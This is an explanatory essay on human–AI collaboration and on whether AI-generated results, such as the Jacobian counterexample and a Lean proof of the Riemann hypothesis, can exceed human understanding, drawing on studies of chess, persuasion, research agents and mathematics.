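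For some years, teams of people and computers beat the strongest chess programs playing alone. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a 2005 internet tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had programs, apparently because they were better at choosing which positions to examine and which program to trust.

According to the LessWrong post, the human partner in chess became useless around 2013. The date is hard to establish, because nearly all top-level games in correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, now end in draws, making it hard to tell whether the players add anything. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that in chess a person "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI".

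They attribute this to speed and think few other tasks resemble chess. When a task requires superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. The LessWrong post replies that predicting protein structures and proving theorems do not depend on speed, and machines have overtaken people there too. This is only half right about proteins. AlphaFold did depend on speed, but biologists had fast computers before it, so they lacked more than speed.

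### Do people improve on an AI's advice?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in which people had help from an AI. The AI was usually a system that sorted cases into categories and showed its answer. To compare the experiments, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the typical spread of the scores. On this scale, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, which means the average pair outperformed about 74 per cent of people working without AI. But the pairs did 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

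How well people and AI did together depended greatly on which was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that pairs gained 0.46 over the better partner when the person was better, and lost 0.54 when the AI was. In one typical experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. In another, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached only 69 per cent.

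It is hard to improve on a stronger partner. Suppose, for example, that an AI gets 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, a person gets 70 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions in every 100, and the AI will be right on 27 of those.

| What the person does when they disagree | The pair's score |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 80 |
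| Always accepts the AI's answer | 90 |
| Always picks the right answer | 97 |

To beat the AI, the person must pick the right side in more than 27 of 34 disagreements, or about four in five. The person could gain at most seven points, but is much more likely to lose some. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which people discounted an AI's advice when it was right, a habit that does little harm as long as the person is the better judge.

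These experiments came before most of today's language models, but newer ones have similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same group, covers 1,955 comparisons and finds that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Most studies of AI assistance therefore cannot show whether the person contributed anything. Individual results also vary enormously, so the averages do not reliably predict the result for any one job.

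People may do better once they have learned when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in the 2024 review and finds somewhat better joint results where people learned afterwards whether they had been right. When the AI explained its advice, human–AI pairs tended to do better than the better partner alone if people got this feedback, and worse if they didn't. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results. Still, a doctor who has worked with one system for years would plausibly use it better than a volunteer who is new to it.

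People can always copy an AI's answer, but in experiments so far, on average, they have not done so at the right moments. This counts against the objection that people with AI match AI by definition.

### Debaters against an AI

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved opinion than the control conversations did.

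| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research, choice of topics | 8.3 | 4.6 |
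| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have written at any point. After using it, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

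The AI's main advantage was its writing speed. Before coaching, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed version. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims predicted this less well, so the AI's advantage did not come only from giving people more true information.

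Message for message, the coached debaters were as persuasive as the machine. Chollet could take this as support, since it suggests that the machine's advantage was speed, which a tool might supply. The experiment didn't test whether one could, so although it is strong evidence about well-prepared people, it is weak evidence about people with good tools. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and nobody could start typing until the other person had replied. With pasting allowed, a campaigner with a library of ready-made paragraphs could have sent many more facts a minute. They would still have had to read each message and choose a paragraph, so they would probably not have kept up with the AI, but the gap might have been much smaller.

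In the fourth experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversations, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7. Among volunteers who answered again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the people's effect had become too small to detect.

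Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own interests. They had said in advance that giving up a £20 bonus to charity is a poor test of this, because people often give to charity anyway, so a £1 donation doesn't refute them. According to the LessWrong post, the evidence is already falsifying the prediction, partly because of a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in debates. But that study didn't test the prediction, since people give up nothing by changing their opinion in a debate.

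### Researchers against an agent

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared AI with organised groups of people with tools in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent, a language model that can run programs, search the web and keep working without supervision. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model expects. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

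The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on its own reasoning, a computer, rented graphics chips and web access. The authors had spent months on their papers and used far more chip time. They were AI researchers working in 2026, so they may well have used AI too. If so, the comparison was between an AI alone and teams that had AI among their tools.

The agent did nearly all the engineering by itself. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors scored its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought its first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agent tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, decided too soon that they had failed and moved on to less interesting ones. For the paper on personas, it planned about 42 hours of exploration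 but settled on a method after five.

An AI reviewer in the setup accepted none of the drafts in fifteen rounds, and it noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims when it should have started again. It finished both projects with more than half its money unspent, so working faster would hardly have helped. It lacked the judgement to see that a line of research was failing while there was still time to try another.

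Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and that they had their own answers to the same questions. Kapoor and Narayanan were on the core team, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated one of the projects with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way, although it spent all its money in just over two days. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question beforehand expected the agent to get stuck on errors that it couldn't fix, but it rarely did. Better models may overcome the other weaknesses as well.

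AI has done much better where results are easy to score. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat experts at improving a single number, such as the time needed to train a small language model. In mathematics, Smith reports that an AI has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be run backwards. Mathematicians had paper, colleagues and, for most of that time, computers. The universality argument implies that they could have found the answer too, but nobody knows how much longer it would have taken.

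## Could machines reach results that people cannot understand?

In November 2026, mathematicians used computers to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person had read in full. Whether such a proof is beyond human understanding depends on what understanding means. A person might use a result, check it, follow each step behind it or grasp why it holds, and can often do some of these without the others. For example, someone can check that 1 + 3 + 5 = 3² without grasping why the first n odd numbers always add up to n².

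| Ability | With the odd numbers |
|---|---|
| Using the rule | Saying that the first hundred odd numbers add up to 10,000 |
| Checking a result | Adding the hundred numbers on a calculator |
| Following the steps | Seeing that the next odd number is 2n + 1, and that n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)² |
| Grasping why | Drawing a square of dots and noticing that each odd number forms an L-shaped border that makes the next square |

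Many people can follow the algebra that connects odd numbers to squares without seeing why they are connected. A machine can use and check results for a person, and a group can follow a long proof if each member takes a few pages. Grasping a result is harder to delegate, because one person has to bring the main ideas together, and people can relate only about four things at once.

### Are some truths closed to human minds?

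The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument that human understanding is limited in principle in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey cannot form the concept of an electron, and McGinn sees no reason why people should be free of such gaps.

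McGinn's example is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People know their experiences through introspection, but they can't learn about the brain that way. They can perceive the brain, but only as an object in space, and no arrangement of parts in space seems to explain an experience. Scientists also infer things they cannot see, but McGinn argues that they infer only what they need to explain what they have perceived, so they will never arrive at this property.

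That last step is the weakest. Physicists reached concepts such as quantum spin, which resembles nothing anyone has seen, largely by following the mathematics. McGinn's argument also doesn't show whether a machine would form better concepts than people do, since a machine that studied brains through cameras and sensors would start from the same kind of evidence.

Philosophers often call McGinn and others who share his view the new mysterians. In *The end of science?* (2020), Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis accuse them of confusing different limits. Representational access is the ability to develop an accurate scientific account of something, while imaginative understanding is an immediate, intuitive grasp of that account. Someone who has the algebra of the odd numbers but not the picture has representational access without imaginative understanding. An earlier version of the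 paper, *The end of inquiry?* (2018), asks whether science would end by hitting a brick wall or by slowly sinking into a swamp, and the swamp sounds much more like what a limit would be in practice.

Boudry and colleagues also think that asking what an unaided brain can understand is uninformative, since people think with instruments, notation and one another. They argue that people can combine these aids in new ways with no known limit, so for every supposed mystery, the pessimist should show that no possible combination would bring people any closer to a solution.

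This is a fair reply to anyone who calls a problem permanent merely because nobody has solved it yet, but as a general standard it is nearly impossible to meet. In 1837, Pierre Wantzel ruled out every combination of two tools, the straightedge and compass, when he proved that they cannot divide every angle into three equal parts. This was possible because those tools allow only a few kinds of step, and he could describe exactly which lengths they produce. Nobody can give such a description of all possible instruments, notations and programs, many of which don't exist yet.

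So a pessimist who fails the test hasn't proved that a problem is beyond people, though it might be. Endless combinations don't guarantee that people can reach everything. For example, someone with only even-numbered weights can combine them forever without making an odd total. Where mathematicians have proved limits on every possible procedure, as Turing did, those limits apply to machines too.

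### Can people understand anything that can be explained?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He reasons that a person can in principle carry out any computation a machine can, so a machine's only advantages are speed and memory, which people can add by using computers. In his view, anything people still could not understand would have no explanation, so a machine could not explain it either.

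The obvious objection is that a person must be able to follow an explanation within a lifetime. Someone who read a 17-million-line explanation at one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need nearly 24 years to finish and would have forgotten most of it by then. A hundred people could divide it up and read it in about three months, but each would know only one per cent of it.

Deutsch can answer that this is only a practical limit. But a computer doesn't remove it the way it removes the labour of arithmetic, because people don't gain understanding by having a computer read an explanation for them. For Deutsch's claim to hold, people must be able to shorten every explanation, perhaps by inventing better concepts, until one person can take in the main ideas. Mathematicians have often done this with long proofs, but nobody has shown that it is always possible.

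### How can people judge methods that exceed their abilities?

In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys (2004) argues that human abilities are no longer the ultimate standard of correctness in science. He says computers have extended what people can do with mathematics much as instruments extended what they could observe. He also distinguishes science that people do with computers from science that computers do alone. When people are involved, results have to be in a form they can take in, such as a graph or a short formula, but this constraint would not apply to computers working alone.

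Nearly all science so far has involved people, so they still have to decide whether to trust methods that exceed their own abilities. Humphreys called this problem the anthropocentric predicament in a 2009 paper. Early telescope users could partly solve it by looking at a distant tower and then walking over to it. Scientists similarly test a simulation on cases they can solve by other means. But the simulation may still fail on the cases they can't solve any other way, which are usually the ones that interest them most.

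Mathematicians have a better solution in proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language in which people or machines can write proofs for a computer to verify. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code, the kernel, checks proofs by applying basic logical rules. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. A person can understand the rules and read the kernel, even if they could not apply it to millions of lines by hand. This method works only where fixed rules determine whether an answer is right. No such rules exist for judging a proposal for running an economy, so people would have to try it to find out whether it works.

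### Laws that nobody can state simply

Noah Smith uses the term "cloud laws" for regularities that machines could use but people could not put into words. His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind how people communicate and made little progress, and then language models learned to write fluently from examples. He thinks economics, politics and the behaviour of plasmas might also follow such laws.

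A cloud law can't be a rule with no pattern at all. Suppose twenty yes-or-no measurements determine whether a batch of steel will crack, but with no pattern in how they do so. The full rule is then a table of 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. A machine could look up the right row at once, and so could a person with a computer. Neither could understand why the rule holds, because there is nothing to understand beyond the table itself. Neither could predict whether a batch would crack unless someone had already tested one with the same twenty measurements.

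A machine can therefore learn a useful cloud law only if the law has enough structure to predict cases outside the training examples. The law must be simpler than a complete table, but it might still be millions of numbers long, as AlphaFold's learned rule is. Smith may well be right that there are many such laws, but it would be very hard to show that any one of them has no shorter form, because no general method exists for finding the shortest description of a set of data. Researchers have also found some simple mechanisms inside language models, such as the clock faces they use for addition, so part of what looks like a cloud may have a simple explanation that nobody has found yet.

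Some critics reject the idea of a superior intelligence whose reasoning cannot be explained to people. They argue that if no colleague could follow a mathematician's proof, even with unlimited time, the mathematician has failed to communicate a proof and may have produced only noise. They add that any expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time.

But a machine could be right without being able to explain why. Zeiss makes smooth mirrors by methods that nobody can fully describe. An output that passes a proof checker or cures patients is not noise, even if nobody can explain it. The critics' argument also assumes unlimited time, which people don't have. They do have a point about outputs that nobody can explain, check or use, because nobody would have grounds for calling those outputs intelligent.

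### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Lisa Schut and colleagues tested in 2025 whether people could learn from a machine far better than they were at chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, had learned the game by playing against itself. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal vectors that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse alternatives. To test whether a pattern was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions. They also discarded patterns already common in human games.

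Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and tried a new set. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often afterwards, by about 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player had only about a dozen puzzles in each test, so the smallest gain is roughly one more correct answer. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles.

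The grandmasters saw only moves, with no explanation, so they had to work out the ideas themselves. The study is good evidence that people can absorb some of what a superhuman system has learned. It is much weaker evidence of how much they can absorb, because the researchers had already removed the patterns they couldn't teach to another machine.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture is the clearest case so far of people understanding a machine's result. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches the space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never flattens or folds space locally. The conjecture was that any such map could be undone by another polynomial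 map.

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, for instance, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (entry dated 20 July 2026). The conjecture remains open for maps of two variables.

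People could check the counterexample immediately, but they couldn't see where it came from. Tao (2026) wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it looked like "a massive miracle". A typical map of this degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust, but 1,329 coefficients of its Jacobian determinant would have to vanish.

Tao then rebuilt the example from the multiplication of simple polynomials. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) splits into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which root goes with the linear factor. Multiplying the factors therefore sends three pairs to the same cubic, which is why three points merge. But a slight change in the cubic moves each root only slightly, so the root that went with the linear factor can still be identified after the change, and the map is locally reversible. Tao still had to show that a suitable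 set of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He did this by calculation and said he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Other mathematicians soon explained and extended the result. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits David Speyer with a geometric explanation, given on 23 July and based on the tangent lines of a plane curve, and extends the idea to every higher dimension. Van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, looked in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* for a way somebody could have found the counterexample without AI. Starting from the polynomial x + x²y, he made the simplest choice he could at each stage, until he had only one number, λ, left to find. It had to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, whose only solution is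 −2/3, and the resulting map is Alpöge's with its inputs and outputs rescaled.

Van den Essen already knew that a counterexample existed, and one of the formulas in Alpöge's map had suggested his starting point. His paper shows that the answer was never beyond human understanding, though not that people were about to find it on their own. AI also helped with some of this work. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot, and Gao used Claude Fable 5 for parts of his proofs and writing.

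In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", because machines can easily check large numbers of polynomials. The later papers count against his view. Tao thought brute force was very unlikely to have found the map, and Gao's construction produces families of counterexamples from one idea.

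### Hundreds of proofs at once

Three months later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model to which it had given about 4,000 problems. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), they fall into 372 groups of related results, so many of the papers are consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the work. The group did not endorse the proofs, and it asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

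Checking began immediately and found mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) say in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

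A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in. Suppose someone wants a theorem about all even numbers but mistakenly types a condition that no number can meet. The checker will accept a proof of that statement, which is true only because it applies to no numbers. People still have to read the statement and decide whether it means what they intended.

Mathematicians also have to make sure that they are reading the right proof. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The release included a paper and a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof don't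 correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician could therefore understand the whole paper without knowing how the checked proof works.

Experts have made more progress with one result from the October release, which concerns the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians use the zeta function to study how prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker and says only that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. One of OpenAI's manuscripts gives 7/8 for this number, and another gives a weaker result of 11/12.

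Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) says that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. People had helped by editing the 11/12 manuscript to make it easier to read. According to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, the manuscript also draws on earlier techniques of the mathematicians Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł. Dunn said in October that he believed the 11/12 version was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it.

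### A proof too long to read

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code and a short note, without a conventional paper.

This proof was checked much more thoroughly than the October papers. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two separate tools also confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics, and specialists had carefully examined that statement. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* adds that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. An undetected fault is still possible, but it would have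 to affect all these programs in the same way.

People therefore understand what the proof establishes and why they should trust it, but they don't yet understand most of its reasoning. Alpöge had the starting idea and steered the work towards a promising setting. In the note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Techno-Science reports that Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all the arguments.

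He expects mathematicians to simplify the proof enormously. The Jacobian case gives this some support, since an apparent miracle there turned out to have a short explanation. But that counterexample fitted into three lines, and nobody knows how short a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a separate 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. The draft is unfinished and has known problems, but if he or others can repair it, mathematicians will have a proof they can follow, even if the one in Lean stays too long for anyone to read.
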